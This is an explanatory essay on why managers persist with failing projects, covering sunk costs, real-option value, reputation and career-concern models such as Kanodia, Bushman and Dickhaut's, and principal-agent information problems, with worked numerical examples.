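# Why managers persist with failing projects: option value, reputation, private benefits and unequal information

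## What counts as persisting with a failing project

Firms, government agencies and research organisations often discover partway through a project that it is going worse than they had hoped, and must then choose whether to finish it or stop. Since the 1970s, psychologists and economists have studied cases in which managers carried on, and sometimes put in more money, when what they knew by then favoured stopping. Researchers call this pattern escalation of commitment or the sunk cost effect, though most other people know it as throwing good money after bad.

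Whether continuing a project is a mistake depends on what the manager knew at the time and whose gains and losses count. Several of the best-known explanations conflict less than they seem to because they address different questions.

### The rule for continuing

A sunk cost is money, time or effort already spent that no later decision can recover. The textbook rule is to ignore sunk costs and continue a project if what it will bring in from now on exceeds what finishing it will cost. Arkes and Blumer (1985), in *The Psychology of Sunk Cost*, illustrate the rule with two friends, a football game and a blizzard. One friend won his ticket in a radio contest and decides to stay at home, because he would dislike sitting in the snow more than he would enjoy the game. The other paid $12 for his ticket and wants to go so as not to waste it. The $12 is gone whether he goes or not, so if the two friends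 like football and dislike snow equally, they should make the same choice.

The same reasoning carries over to a firm. Suppose a project has cost 60 so far (in millions, say) and finishing it costs 40 more. If the project is good, it then pays 100; if it is bad, it pays nothing. Write p for the probability that it is good. Finishing is worth

100p − 40

and stopping is worth 0, so finishing is worthwhile only if p is above 0.4. The 60 does not appear in the formula. Had the firm spent 6, or 600, the threshold would still be 0.4.

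At p = 0.5, the firm is right to finish the project, even though it can no longer make a profit and starting may have been a mistake. The whole project costs 100 and pays at most 100. Presumably the first stage ran far over budget, since nobody would have started on these terms. If the firm finishes, it should expect to lose 50 on the project as a whole, but if it stops, it loses 60 for certain.

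A firm can sometimes recover part of what it has spent. If it could sell the half-finished work for 15, then finishing means giving up that 15 as well as paying the 40, and the threshold rises to 0.55. The threshold also depends on how much is left to pay. With 90 spent and only 10 to go, a one-in-ten chance of success is enough to break even, so managers who nearly always finish projects that are nearly complete may be following the rule correctly. Managers who have spent more will therefore tend to be more willing to continue, even if they ignore past spending, which makes the sunk cost effect hard to detect from the outside.

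### How a test changes the odds

The decision depends on p, which changes as news comes in. Economic models normally assume that people revise p by Bayes' rule. People start with the probability they held before the news, then adjust it by comparing how likely such news would be if the project were good with how likely it would be if the project were bad.

Suppose the manager initially thinks the project is equally likely to be good or bad, so p is 0.5 and finishing is worth 10. The engineers then run a test that gives disappointing results for 30% of good projects and 70% of bad ones. Out of 100 such projects, 15 of the 50 good ones and 35 of the 50 bad ones would get disappointing results. After a disappointing result, p is therefore 15/50, or 0.3, and finishing is worth 100 × 0.3 − 40 = −10. An encouraging result would have raised p to 0.7 and the value of finishing to 30.

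A p of 0.3 is far from proof that the project is bad, because a manager who finishes it anyway will succeed three times in ten.

### When carrying on is an error

An escalation error is continuing a project when stopping or switching is worth more, given what the decision maker knows. In the example, finishing after the disappointing test is an escalation error of size 10. The first best is the decision that maximises the project's expected value, ignoring anyone's reputation or private gain. In the example, it is to finish after an encouraging test and stop after a disappointing one.

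Kanodia, Bushman and Dickhaut (1989), in *Escalation Errors and the Sunk Cost Effect*, make the definition precise for a manager who can switch to another project. The manager picks one of two projects and later learns that conditions favour the other, which they call disconfirming information. They assume that switching then raises expected returns by more than it costs. An escalation error occurs whenever the manager's strategy leaves any positive probability of staying with the original project after disconfirming information, so even a manager who switches nine times in ten commits the error the tenth time.

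Under both versions, whether the decision was an error depends on what the manager knew at the time, not on how the project turned out. A manager who finished a project at p = 0.5 and saw it fail had bad luck but made no escalation error, while one who finished at p = 0.3 made an error even if the project succeeded. Lists of famous fiascos therefore deserve some suspicion, because their compilers usually pick cases by how they ended.

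Managers can also make the opposite mistake of abandoning a promising project too early. Nickel, Schuhmacher and Kuester, who ran two experiments with innovation managers, call this an omission error and persisting with a failing project a commission error. In the example, stopping at p = 0.5 loses an expected 10, the same as finishing at p = 0.3. Omission errors probably attract less notice, because nobody finds out what the abandoned project would have paid. A firm that tries to eliminate escalation can easily end up with more omission errors.

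### Who decides, and who knows

So far one person has owned the project, run it and read the test. In a company, different people usually do these things. Jensen and Meckling (1976), in *Theory of the Firm*, define an agency relationship as a contract in which a principal engages an agent to perform some service and gives the agent some authority to decide. Here the principal is usually the board, acting for the firm's owners, and the agent is the manager. If both look after their own interests, the agent will not always do what is best for the principal. Jensen and Meckling open their paper with Adam Smith's complaint, from 1776, that company directors watch over other people's money less anxiously than partners watch over their own.

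There are three kinds of agency cost: what the principal spends on monitoring, what the agent spends on guarantees of good behaviour, and the loss that remains because the agent's decisions still differ from those that would serve the principal best. Suppose a manager finishes the project whatever the test shows. If finishing after a bad result costs the firm 10, and half of all results are bad, the expected loss before the test is 5. If having an outside engineer read the test would prevent this loss entirely, the board should pay at most 5 to hire one.

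The way organisations divide up decisions gives boards some protection. Fama and Jensen (1983) argue that when decision makers do not bear the main financial risk, organisations have some people propose decisions and carry them out, and others approve them and monitor the results. The manager proposes to spend the last 40, and the board approves or refuses.

That protection depends on what the board can see. Private information is what the manager knows about the project that the board or the labour market cannot observe. If only the manager has seen the test result, the board knows that the manager wants to finish and will later learn whether the project paid off. But it may still believe that p is 0.5 when it decides, and approving the money is correct given that belief.

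In the economic models, a manager's reputation is the probability outsiders assign to the manager being able, or to the project being good, given what they have seen. They update it by the same arithmetic as in the test example, using the manager's choices as evidence. Stopping a project can therefore hurt the manager's reputation without doing the firm the same harm, and Kanodia and colleagues base their explanation of escalation on that possibility.

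### The puzzle

Kanodia and colleagues open with a department manager who buys expensive production equipment and soon afterwards learns of other equipment that would do the same work more cheaply. Switching makes financial sense, but the manager refuses, saying it would waste the investment already made. This is puzzling if the manager is competent.

Barry Staw, a researcher in organisational behaviour, had posed the question more than a decade earlier in *Knee-Deep in the Big Muddy* (Staw, 1976). He suggested that bad results from an investment can lead people to commit more to it, rather than reverse their decision as is commonly expected. He had 240 business students play the part of someone making a company's investment decisions, and varied both how the first decision turned out and whether the student was personally responsible for it. *Escalation of Commitment in Individual and Group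 Decision Making* (Bazerman, Giuliano and Appelman, 1984) summarises this line of work as showing that people who got bad news about an investment put more additional money into it if they had made the first decision themselves than if a colleague had. Who made the first decision does not affect what the next dollar will earn, so a purely forward-looking rule gives no reason for the difference.

Arkes and Blumer put the question in terms of money already spent. They asked students to imagine running an airline company that had put $10 million into developing a plane invisible to radar. When the work is 90% complete, a rival starts selling a plane that does the same and is faster and cheaper to run. Of 48 students, 41 would have spent the last tenth of the budget. When nothing had yet been spent and an employee proposed using $1 million to develop such a plane, only 10 of 60 agreed. The gap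 is large, but the comparison is not quite clean, because $1 million that completes a $10 million plane may buy a better plane than $1 million spent from scratch. To address this, Arkes and Blumer repeated the second version with a $10 million plane, and again 10 of 60 agreed. But these students had ten times as much still to pay, which is a good forward-looking reason to refuse.

Psychologists explain the puzzle mainly by self-justification and loss aversion. People who chose a course of action want to show themselves and others that the choice was sound, and they do so by putting in more money. Loss aversion is the tendency to feel a loss more strongly than an equal gain. Stopping turns the 60 into a certain loss, while finishing keeps some chance of avoiding it. Attempts to repeat Staw's result have had mixed success. *Escalation of commitment is independent of numeracy and cognitive reflection*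 (Białek and colleagues, 2021) found no escalation among 365 participants, while *A Replication and Extension of Three Studies Investigating Escalation of Commitment* (2025) reported partial support.

*The Escalation of Commitment To a Course of Action* (Staw, 1981) traces the cycle of escalation to the fact that people who have suffered a setback can often recoup their losses by committing more to the same course. *A Theory of Ex Post Rationalization* (2021) lists concern for reputation among the possible causes of sunk-cost effects, but notes that economics still has no standard theory of them with broad scope.

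### Good for the firm, good for the manager, good for everyone else

Part of the disagreement comes from confusing three questions: whether continuing is good for the firm, for the manager, and for people outside the firm. A project can fail by one of these standards and succeed by another.

After the disappointing test, finishing is worth −10 to the firm. Suppose finishing also keeps the manager's team together and delays an unpleasant meeting with the board, and that the manager would give up 3 of salary for these benefits. If the manager bears almost none of the firm's loss, finishing is sensible for the manager, but it is still an escalation error. Suppose instead that the test was encouraging and finishing is worth 30 to the firm, but the finished product will do an expected 50 of harm to people who have no claim on the firm. Finishing leaves the world as a whole 20 worse off, but it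 is not an escalation error, because that term covers only the project's value to its owners. Conversely, a project that loses its owners 10 may be worth finishing from everyone else's point of view if other firms can learn enough from the results.

Option value, the value of being able to decide later with better information, affects whether continuing is worthwhile for the firm. Someone who defends a project on this ground is arguing that continuing was not an error, because the simple calculation 100p − 40 left out the option value and so understated what continuing was worth.

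Explanations based on reputation and private benefits (anything the manager gains from continuing that the owners do not share) explain why a manager continues a project even though the firm loses by it. They also depend heavily on private information, since a board that had seen the test could refuse the last 40.

The psychological account is also about the manager, but it usually describes persistence that serves neither the firm nor the manager's own interests, judged calmly. The line between it and the economic account is blurry. If a manager would pay to avoid admitting a waste of money, an economist can count that relief as another private benefit, which makes persisting rational. A more useful distinction is whether the motive depends on an audience. A manager protecting a reputation needs someone watching whose opinion affects future pay or prospects, whereas self-justification can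 keep a manager going even when nobody is watching.

None of these explanations covers whether continuing is good for people outside the firm, a question to which managers may give little weight. Armstrong's *Social Irresponsibility in Management* describes a role-playing exercise, the Panalba case, in which groups acting as managers decided what to do about a dangerous drug their company was selling. None of the 57 control groups was willing to withdraw it, and 79% took active steps to prevent its removal from the market. In a questionnaire, 97% of respondents classed the decision as irresponsible. The exercise involved no real patients or profits. But a company in that position could have loyal managers and a fully informed board, and keep selling the drug without making any escalation error by the owners' standard.

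## When continuing is the right decision: the value of waiting for information

After the disappointing test, the chance that the project is good has fallen to 0.3 and finishing it is worth −10. That figure applies when the firm must either spend the last 40 now or give up for good, but firms can often spend a little more first to find out whether the project is worth finishing.

### Paying to find out

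Suppose the engineers can run a second test, which costs 10 and reveals for certain whether the project is good before the firm commits the 40. Three times in ten the result is good, and the firm spends 40 to earn 100. Seven times in ten the result is bad, and the firm stops. The plan is worth

0.3 × (100 − 40) − 10 = 8

Stopping immediately is worth 0, so the first-best choice is to run the test. A manager who asks for the 10 is not making an escalation error, but one who asked for the whole 40 would be.

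If management would finish the project whatever the second test showed, the plan would be worth 0.3 × 100 − 40 − 10 = −20, because the firm would pay for information it didn't use. Being able to stop saves the firm 40 seven times in ten, which accounts for the difference of 28 between the two plans. Economists call the opportunity to decide after seeing the result a real option, after the financial contracts that give their holder the right, but not the obligation, to buy or sell something later.

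In intermediate cases, management would probably stop after a bad result but might not. The value of the plan falls by 2.8 for every ten-percentage-point increase in the chance that management finishes a bad project anyway. If that chance is above about 29%, the firm would do better to stop today.

The test is also not worth running at every level of confidence:

| Probability that the project is good | Finish now | Test, then decide | Test, then finish anyway |
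|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | −30 | −4 | −40 |
| 0.3 | −10 | 8 | −20 |
| 0.5 | 10 | 20 | 0 |
| 0.8 | 40 | 38 | 30 |

The firm should stop if the probability of success is below one in six (about 0.17), finish without paying for the test if it is above 0.75, and test first if it is in between. The option to test therefore lowers the threshold for giving up from 0.4 to about 0.17, so a manager who continues at 0.3 may be doing what the owners would want.

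The value of waiting depends on how accurate the test is. If the engineers could only repeat their first test, which gives the wrong result 30% of the time, an encouraging result would raise the probability of success back to 0.5, where finishing is worth 10. They would get such a result 42% of the time, so the repeat is worth 4.2 and the firm should not pay 10 for it. Waiting six months to learn more is justified only if the new information is likely enough to change the decision and is worth more than six months of costs.

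### How long to wait for a success

Many projects have no single test that shows whether they are good. A research team may work for months with nothing to show and then make a breakthrough, or never make one. Halac and Kremer (2018) model such a project in *Experimenting with Career Concerns*. Successes arrive at random times if the project is good and never arrive if it is bad. This is called good-news learning, in which a period without success makes the project look worse.

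Write x for what the project pays per year while it runs, which is negative here because the work costs money. Write λ for the average number of successes a year if the project is good, and r for the discount rate, which measures how much less a payoff is worth for each year of delay. Each success pays 1. A manager who cares only about the value of the project should stop when the probability that it is good has fallen to

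−x / [λ(1 + (λ + x)/r)]

With x = −0.5, λ = 1 and r = 0.5, the formula gives 0.25. The first success pays 1 and proves that the project is good. A project known to be good earns an average of 1 − 0.5 = 0.5 a year, and at this discount rate that income is worth 0.5/0.5 = 1 today. The first success is therefore worth 2. Working costs 0.5 a year and brings a first success at a rate of p a year, so costs and gains balance when 2p = 0.5, or p = 0.25. Someone who counts only the immediate payoff of 1, and not the value of knowing that the project is good, stops at p = 0.5.

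The gap between the two cutoffs is large. If the project starts with a probability of 0.6 and has no success, the short-sighted manager quits after about five months and the far-sighted one after about eighteen. Throughout the thirteen months in between, the project loses money on average, but the owners are right to keep funding it. After eighteen months, 22% of good projects will still have had no success, and the firm will abandon them even though it made the right decision with the information it had. If it had quit at five months, it would have abandoned 67% of good projects.

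More patient owners should wait longer. With a discount rate of 0.1 instead of 0.5, the cutoff falls to about 0.08. But even they should stop once the project reaches the cutoff, because the hope of a later breakthrough no longer justifies the cost. A manager who also cares about reputation will continue past it. Under bad-news learning, in which failures arrive at random times and a single failure proves the project bad, Halac and Kremer's first best is to stop at the first failure, because the firm has nothing left to learn and continuing has no option value.

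### Staying in a losing market

A firm can have a similar reason to stay in a market where it is losing money. In 1989 the economist Avinash Dixit published a model of a firm that has to pay a fixed sum to enter a market where the price changes unpredictably. In the model, the firm should wait to enter until the price is well above the level that would just cover its costs, and once in, it should stay until the price is well below its running costs. Between those two prices, firms in the market should stay in and firms outside should stay out, even if their prospects are identical. Dixit and Robert Pindyck developed the approach in their 1994 book *Investment under Uncertainty*.

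Suppose a firm will lose 4 this year if it stays in a market. There is a 50% chance that the market will recover by next year, in which case being in it will be worth 20. Otherwise the firm will leave. Staying is therefore worth 0.5 × 20 − 4 = 6. Leaving now is worth only 0.5 × (20 − 15) = 2.5 if coming back would cost 15, but 10 if coming back would be free. The firm should stay through the bad year whenever re-entry costs more than 8.

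Staying in to avoid the cost of re-entry can look much like the sunk cost effect. A firm that would pay 15 to re-enter probably paid about 15 to get in, so a comparison across industries will show firms staying longest where they have spent the most. Of these two costs, only the cost of re-entry is relevant to the decision to stay. McGrath, Ferrier and Mendelow, citing Dixit's work, note in *Real Options as Engines of Choice and Heterogeneity* that firms stay with underperforming investments longer than a simple comparison of expected income and cost would suggest. That fits the option account, but it would also be true if managers were just stubborn.

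Tiwana, Keil and Fichman (2006) likewise suggest that managers may continue troubled software projects because the projects contain options, such as the chance to stop later or to build something else on the same work. Most earlier researchers had treated continuing such projects as irrational.

### What past spending says about the future

The rule in the first section was to ignore sunk costs. McAfee, Mialon and Mialon (2010), in *Do Sunk Costs Matter?*, argue that people are often right to take them into account, because of what they can learn from past spending, because of their reputations, or because they are short of time or money. The first of these reasons does not contradict the rule, because a firm can use what it has spent, and the results, to revise its estimate of what finishing will cost.

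Suppose a firm is digging a tunnel that will be worth 100 when finished, and pays for the work in instalments of 20. The tunnel will need one, two, three or four instalments, all equally likely. At the outset the firm expects to pay 50, so the project has an expected net value of 50. After three instalments without a breakthrough, the firm knows that one more will finish the tunnel, so continuing is worth 80. Each instalment lowers the expected cost of finishing, so the firm should become more willing to continue as it spends more.

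Now suppose the firm is looking for a drug instead, also worth 100. The firm thinks there is an even chance that the drug exists. If it does, each instalment of 20 has an even chance of finding it. The first instalment therefore has a one-in-four chance of success and is worth paying. If it fails, the chance that the drug exists drops to one in three, and the next instalment has only a one-in-six chance of success. The firm should then stop, although spending 20 without finishing was a reason to continue the tunnel.

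The two cases differ in their hazard, the chance that the next bit of spending will complete the project given that nothing so far has. The hazard rises in the tunnel and falls in the drug search. In a passage quoted in the essay *Are Sunk Costs Fallacies?*, McAfee and colleagues point out that past spending is irrelevant in their model only if the hazard is exactly constant, which would be a coincidence.

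They also argue that a large loss suggests the project's returns vary more than the firm had thought, and that this variation makes an option more valuable. Suppose a project costs 40 to finish and is equally likely to pay 30 or 50. If the firm can find out which before paying, the project is worth 5. If the payoffs are 0 and 80 instead, the average is the same but the project is worth 20, because the firm keeps the larger gain and can still abandon the project if the payoff is 0. Greater variation does raise the option's value, but a large loss usually lowers the expected payoff too, and the first effect isn't necessarily bigger.

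Trying out a new project requires an investment up front, which a person or firm with little time left has less opportunity to recover. McAfee and colleagues conclude that such people and firms should be slower to abandon what they are already doing.

Others have reached similar conclusions with different arguments. Northcraft and Wolf (1984), in *Dollars, Sense, and Sunk Costs*, proposed judging a losing project by the rate of return on its remaining costs, which changes as more of the total is spent. *Mnemonomics* (2011) explains the sunk cost effect as a result of limited memory. Someone who no longer remembers why a project looked attractive can still infer from the high price they paid to start it that they must have expected a lot from it. An experiment in the paper gave this theory some support.

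Biologists have faced the same problem of interpretation. Robert Trivers suggested in 1972 that animal parents favour older offspring because they have already invested more in them. Dawkins and Carlisle replied in 1976 that older offspring also need less further investment. *Are Sunk Costs Fallacies?* describes an experiment that separates the two explanations. Experimenters removed four pups from mother mice that had been raising eight, a few hours before a male intruder appeared. These mothers defended their litters no harder than mothers that had only ever had four. They seem to have responded to the value of their remaining pups rather than to their past investment.

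Guenzel (2020) studied changes in past spending that reveal nothing about the future. In company mergers, stock market movements after the signing of a binding agreement changed the price the buyer paid. Buyers who happened to pay more were slower to sell the business later, which information about the business's prospects cannot easily explain.

### When the news is ambiguous

In 1987 the management researcher Michael Bowen argued that much of what psychologists call escalation is a dilemma rather than an error. As Radzicki, Bowen and colleagues summarise the argument in *The Dynamics of the Escalation Phenomenon*, bad results can show a manager that a project is failing only if there is a standard, set beforehand, to compare them with. Most of the situations that researchers had studied had no such standard, and both the feedback and the prospects were ambiguous. Radzicki and colleagues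 also complain that the literature never explained how a project can be both "failing" and "uncertain".

Their main case is Expo 86, the world's fair in Vancouver. Its projected cost rose from $78 million to $1.5 billion, and the estimated operating loss eventually passed $300 million. Jerry Ross and Barry Staw had treated the fair as a model case of escalation, in which British Columbia's premier, William Bennett, became more committed as the news got worse. In an interview with Radzicki and colleagues, Bennett said that the fair was meant to attract international attention, tourists and trade, and to leave the province with a developed site and better infrastructure. If those were its goals, a large operating loss did not show that the fair had failed.

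Bennett had obvious reasons to describe the fair this way afterwards, and his goals were so broad that it is hard to imagine a result that would have failed to meet them. But Ross and Staw cannot show from budgets alone that continuing was a mistake either, if the government expected benefits that the budgets left out.

Bowen is right that an outsider cannot identify an escalation error without knowing what the manager was trying to achieve, but a manager can still make an error when the news is ambiguous. A 0.3 probability of success is ambiguous, for example, yet finishing the project is a mistake if no further test is available.

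Radzicki and colleagues also built a computer model in which a manager makes no decision error but keeps investing after the benefits stop covering the costs. The manager updates the expected costs and benefits by combining the project's results so far with the original estimates. Steps that look sensible can therefore lead to a bad outcome. But if the original estimates were too optimistic and the manager gives them too much weight, the error may be in the forecast rather than the decision.

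### Who decides what counts as failure

The option argument is easy to abuse, since a manager can nearly always claim that the next few months will be informative. Adner and Levinthal (2004) generalize this objection in *What Is Not a Real Option*. They accept the arithmetic but argue that funding a project in stages gives a firm flexibility only if it actually stops when the results are bad, and that firms exploring new technologies and markets often cannot say what a bad result would be.

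Unlike a financial option, a development project usually has no expiry date. The people running it can also change the design, the target customers and the deadline, whereas the holder of a financial option cannot change what the underlying asset is worth. When a new product misses its technical target, the firm learns only that this team did not reach it in this time with this money. The team might still succeed with another year, or other customers might buy the product as it is. Adner and Levinthal call this problem the "impossibility of proving failure".

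In the running example, suppose the second test result is bad and the manager proposes a different market for the same product. The manager estimates a 0.3 chance of success there and asks for 10 to test it, so the new plan again looks worth 8. If 0.3 is an honest and accurate estimate, the firm should agree, and agree again next time. If the true chance is 0.1, each round loses 4 on average while appearing to be worth 8, and no single result will end the series. Adner later wrote of "rational escalation in the presence of sunk costs" in *Real Options and Resource Reallocation Processes* (2007).

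Whether the estimate is honest depends partly on who makes it. Adner and Levinthal distinguish executives who are "holding the option" from managers who are "being the option". An executive with twenty projects can drop one without much consequence, but the manager of that project knows less about the other nineteen and may lose a career if it closes. Adner and Levinthal spoke to one high-technology firm where people used the name "death row" for projects that the company had formally marked for termination but kept surviving. Delegation can also distort the timing of new investments. Grenadier and Wang (2005), in *Investment Timing, Agency, and Information*, show that when owners leave the decision to a better-informed manager, the manager's option to wait is worth more than the owners', and investment starts later than it should.

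Adner and Levinthal suggest fixing deadlines, milestones and target markets in advance, at least for individual projects. They admit that a firm that stops on schedule will throw away some real discoveries. Suppose that one bad result in five reveals another use for the work, worth 30 after all remaining costs. Freedom to change course then adds 0.7 × 0.2 × 30 = 4.2 to the value of the plan. But that freedom also makes it easier to argue for finishing projects that have no other use. If the chance of finishing a bad project rises by 15 percentage points, the firm loses 4.2, which cancels the gain.

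McGrath and colleagues replied that criteria fixed at the start don't reflect what a firm learns along the way. They also objected to treating abandonment as the main source of flexibility, since a firm can change a project's size or purpose as well as end it. A firm can also stop projects without fixed criteria, by bringing in a new manager, stating a spending limit publicly, or having projects evaluated by people who didn't start them. McGrath and colleagues blamed well-known flops such as the Iridium satellite phone network on a failure to use option reasoning in a disciplined way.

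McGrath and colleagues give the example of a team planning to sell services based on Bluetooth, the short-range wireless technology. The original plan required a large, irreversible investment and assumed that millions of devices would be in use within three years. McGrath persuaded the team to start with small markets where customers would pay straight away. The company later closed the venture as a separate business and moved it into an existing unit, which was easier because the company had spent less. The example partly supports both sides. The team learned and changed course, as McGrath and colleagues recommend, but much of the benefit came from the company's willingness to shut the venture down.

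Two other replies put more trust in firms. In *Real options pricing and organizations*, Kogut and Kulatilaka (2004) argue that ignoring options is costly enough that organisations develop rules of thumb to counter their decision makers' biases. *Do Real Options Lead to Escalation of Commitment?* (2004) argues that escalation occurs mostly outside unregulated, profit-seeking firms, and that when returns are volatile, firms need freedom to choose when to use their options. Adner and Levinthal (2004) respond in *Real options and real tradeoffs* that the commentaries treat a strategic trade-off as a mere problem of implementation.

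On this last point Adner and Levinthal seem to be right. Better management can make the trade-off less severe, but someone still has to decide how much freedom a project's managers get to redefine success. Their argument also gives a way to check whether a firm really manages its projects as options, because such a firm should abandon more of them, and sooner, than other firms do. A company that justifies every project by its option value and never closes one is following the plan worth −20. The evidence that firms limit their losses this way is mixed. The theory predicted that firms that had expanded abroad would have less downside risk, but a study by Reuer and Leiblein, which McGrath and colleagues themselves cite, found no reduction.

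Firms can also be too quick to stop projects. *Toward a behavioral theory of real options* models firms that receive noisy signals about how an investment is doing. Under some conditions, greater uncertainty makes it better to commit to an investment than to stay flexible, the reverse of the usual result. A firm that reacts to every misleading signal will abandon good projects along with bad ones.

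### When continuing is what cannot be undone

So far stopping has been hard to reverse and continuing has kept options open, but sometimes continuing is harder to reverse. In 1974 the economists Kenneth Arrow and Anthony Fisher considered whether to develop a natural area when nobody yet knows how valuable it would be if left alone. Society can still develop the area later, but it cannot undo the development. They showed that this irreversibility counts against developing now, even for a decision maker who cares only about expected value, because going ahead gives up the chance to use later information.

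Suppose a chemical company has nearly finished a plant. There is a 0.8 chance that the ground beneath it is sound, in which case the plant will earn 50. Otherwise the plant will permanently contaminate the site and cost the company 100. Opening now is worth 0.8 × 50 − 0.2 × 100 = 20, so under the simple rule the company should open it. But a one-year survey would show whether the ground is sound, and the delay would cost 8. Waiting is worth 0.8 × 50 − 8 = 32.

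If the company could instead clean up a year's contamination for 10, it should open the plant at once and close it if the survey is unfavourable. This plan is worth 0.8 × 50 − 0.2 × 10 = 38. The survey is just as informative when the damage is permanent, but the company can then use it only by waiting to open.

A pause can have irreversible effects, such as engineers leaving and customers signing with competitors. If restarting after the survey cost 15, waiting would be worth 20, no better than opening now. If the company could learn about the ground only by running the plant, a year's pause would cost 8 and provide no information, and the company would still have to choose between opening and giving up.

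## Why admitting a mistake can reveal low ability

Option value gives a manager a reason to continue that comes from the project itself. But managers also think about their next job, and whoever offers it will judge them partly by how they handled the last project. Economists use the term "career concerns" for the effect of present decisions on future pay and opportunities.

### How the labour market judges managers

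Fama (1980), in *Agency Problems and the Theory of the Firm*, argued that managers' concern for their careers can protect a firm's investors. Shareholders who spread their money over many firms have little reason to watch any one closely, but managers know that their future wages depend on how their firm does.

In Fama's main example, a manager's output is the sum of a slowly changing expected value, which reflects talent and effort, and random noise. Each year employers pay their best estimate of the expected value. Suppose the estimate gives half its weight to last year's output, a quarter to the year before and so on. If a manager slacks off one year and produces 8 less than expected, pay is 4 lower the next year, 2 lower the year after, 1 lower the year after that and so on. With no interest, these cuts eventually add up to the whole 8, which Fama calls full "ex post settling up". A manager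 close to retirement will avoid much of this loss. Others may lose more than the damage they did. Fama notes that a weak article can harm a young economist's reputation more than it harms the publisher.

In *Managerial Incentive Problems*, written in 1982, Holmstrom (1999) modeled this idea formally and found that it holds only under narrow assumptions. In his model, managers work hard so that good results will make them look able. Employers expect this effort and allow for it, so it doesn't mislead them, but a manager who worked less hard would look less able than they are. If ability never changes, managers work less hard as employers learn how able each one is.

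Holmstrom also pointed out that choosing investments tests a manager's talent. Suppose half of managers are able, and that investments succeed 80% of the time for able managers and 40% of the time for the others. A success raises a manager's reputation from 0.5 to 0.67, and a failure lowers it to 0.25. If the wage is 100 times reputation, investing replaces a certain 50 with a 60% chance of 67 and a 40% chance of 25. The average is still 50, so a manager who dislikes risk would rather tell the firm that there was nothing worth investing in. Career concerns lead to an omission error here because investing exposes the manager to judgement, but they can lead to escalation when stopping a project would do so.

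### Seeing the right project late

Kanodia and colleagues based their explanation of escalation on this second possibility. They define talent as foresight. A chess master sees an opponent's plan ten moves before a novice does, and a good engineer discovers the complications in building a dam earlier than a mediocre engineer does.

In their model, some managers know from the start which of the two projects is the right one. The rest have to guess, and find out only when the project is partly complete, at which point they can continue or pay to switch. After the project pays off, other firms compete to hire the manager. These firms know which projects the manager chose and how the last one turned out, but not what the manager knew or when. No one, including the managers, knows for certain who is able.

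Suppose 20 of 100 able managers and 60 of 100 others miss the early signal. Half of those who miss it guess wrong, which leaves 10 able managers and 30 others with the wrong project. Only these 40 have any reason to switch, so anyone who switches has a reputation of 10/40, or 0.25. If all 40 switch, the 90 able managers and 70 others who keep their original projects have a reputation of 90/160, or 0.5625.

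Suppose again that the future wage is 100 times reputation, and for now that employers ignore how projects turn out. A manager who switches will earn 25, and one who continues will earn 56.25. Switching therefore costs the manager 31.25 in future wages, even though it is the right decision.

### Comparing the gain with the wage loss

Kanodia and colleagues use J for the manager's expected gain on the project from switching. Suppose the right project has a 0.8 chance of paying 100, the wrong one has a 0.3 chance of paying 100, and switching costs 22. Then J is 80 − 30 − 22 = 28.

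F is the future wage that a manager expects to lose by being seen to switch. It depends on what other managers do. If each manager with the wrong project switches with probability e, then in the example

F(e) = 100 × [(100 − 10e)/(200 − 40e) − 0.25]

When every manager who should switch does so, e is 1 and F is 31.25. If none of them switch, all 200 managers continue with a reputation of 0.5, and F falls to 25. As more managers hide their mistakes, continuing becomes less impressive, so they gain less by hiding.

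The theorem compares J with these two values of F:

- If J is at least F(1), here 31.25, managers always switch when they should and there are no escalation errors.
- If J is at most F(0), here 25, managers never switch.
- If J lies between the two, managers switch with the probability e that makes F(e) equal to J.

With J = 28, that probability is about 54%. A manager who continues then has a reputation of 0.53 and a wage of 53, exactly 28 more than a switcher earns, so managers with the wrong project are indifferent between continuing and switching. About 21 of the 40 correctly switch, and the 19 who persist commit escalation errors.

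If no manager switches, employers never see a switch, so the model needs an assumption about what they would infer from one. Kanodia and colleagues assume employers would still conclude that the manager had missed the early signal. They also look for equilibria only among strategies of the kind described here, where there is always exactly one. They do not rule out equilibria of other kinds.

Managers as a group gain nothing by hiding their mistakes. Suppose J is 20, so that nobody switches. All 200 managers earn a future wage of 50, and 40 of them lose 20 on their projects. If all 40 had switched, the average wage would still have been 50, because the others would have gained in reputation what the switchers lost. Managers would therefore be better off by an average of 4 each if they could all commit in advance to switching. But once a manager has made a mistake, he or she is better off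 hiding it.

### What the argument needs

Kanodia and colleagues describe a setting in which only the manager knows whether switching is worthwhile. That knowledge is related to the manager's talent, which nobody can observe directly. Others infer the talent from what the manager does, and their inferences affect the manager's future opportunities.

If employers could see everything the manager saw, they would already know who had missed the early signal and would learn nothing more from the choice to switch. A manager with the wrong project would earn 25 either way, and so would switch to gain the 28. Kanodia and colleagues prove that no escalation errors occur in this case. In the example, employers would only need to see the later news, because managers who saw the early signal never start the wrong project.

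The model therefore doesn't fit well with the story that opens their paper, about the manager who would not switch to cheaper equipment. If colleagues know that the other equipment is better, the mistake is already public, and keeping the old machines protects nobody's reputation. A manager in the model would keep quiet about the other equipment. Kanodia and colleagues similarly expect documented escalation errors to come only from settings that shield the decision maker's reputation, such as anonymous studies or accounts collected long afterwards.

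The link to talent is probably the easiest assumption to doubt. If able managers missed the early signal as often as the others, a switch would reflect only bad luck, and F would be zero. The effect can even reverse. Suppose every manager has to guess at the start, but able managers are better at noticing a mistake later, with 80% of them doing so compared with 40% of the others. If those who notice a mistake switch, the switchers are 40 able managers and 20 others, which gives them a reputation of 0.67, compared with 0.43 for those who continue. Managers would then have a reason to switch even from good projects. Whether admitting a mistake hurts a manager's reputation therefore depends on whether employers care more about avoiding mistakes or catching them, and in many jobs they must care about both.

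Employers also have to learn more from the manager's choices than from the results. In the full model they see both. If nobody switches and the chances of success are, as above, 0.8 for the right project and 0.3 for the wrong one, a manager who continues has a reputation of 0.54 after a success and 0.42 after a failure. Both are higher than the 0.25 of a manager who switches, because a failure may be bad luck, while a switch proves that the manager saw the right project late. A manager who persists with the wrong project can expect a reputation of about 0.45, so F(0) falls from 25 to about 20. F(1) stays at 31.25, because if everyone switches when they should, all those who continue have the right project and their results reveal nothing about their ability.

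Persisting helps the manager only because results are unreliable. If the right project always succeeded and the wrong one always failed, a manager who persisted would end up with a reputation of 0.25 anyway and would do better to switch. The manager would also have nothing to hide if employers saw the results but not the switch. We would therefore expect this kind of escalation where results are unreliable and employers can easily see a change of course.

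Finally, pay has to rise with reputation. Kanodia and colleagues derive this from a labour market in which firms can measure performance only roughly and cannot pay negative wages. Firms then cannot design separate contracts that able and less able managers would each choose, so they offer everyone the same contract, which is worth more to managers with better reputations. F is larger when talent makes more difference to an employer. If the wage were 50 times reputation instead of 100, F(1) would be about 16, and a manager with J = 28 would always switch.

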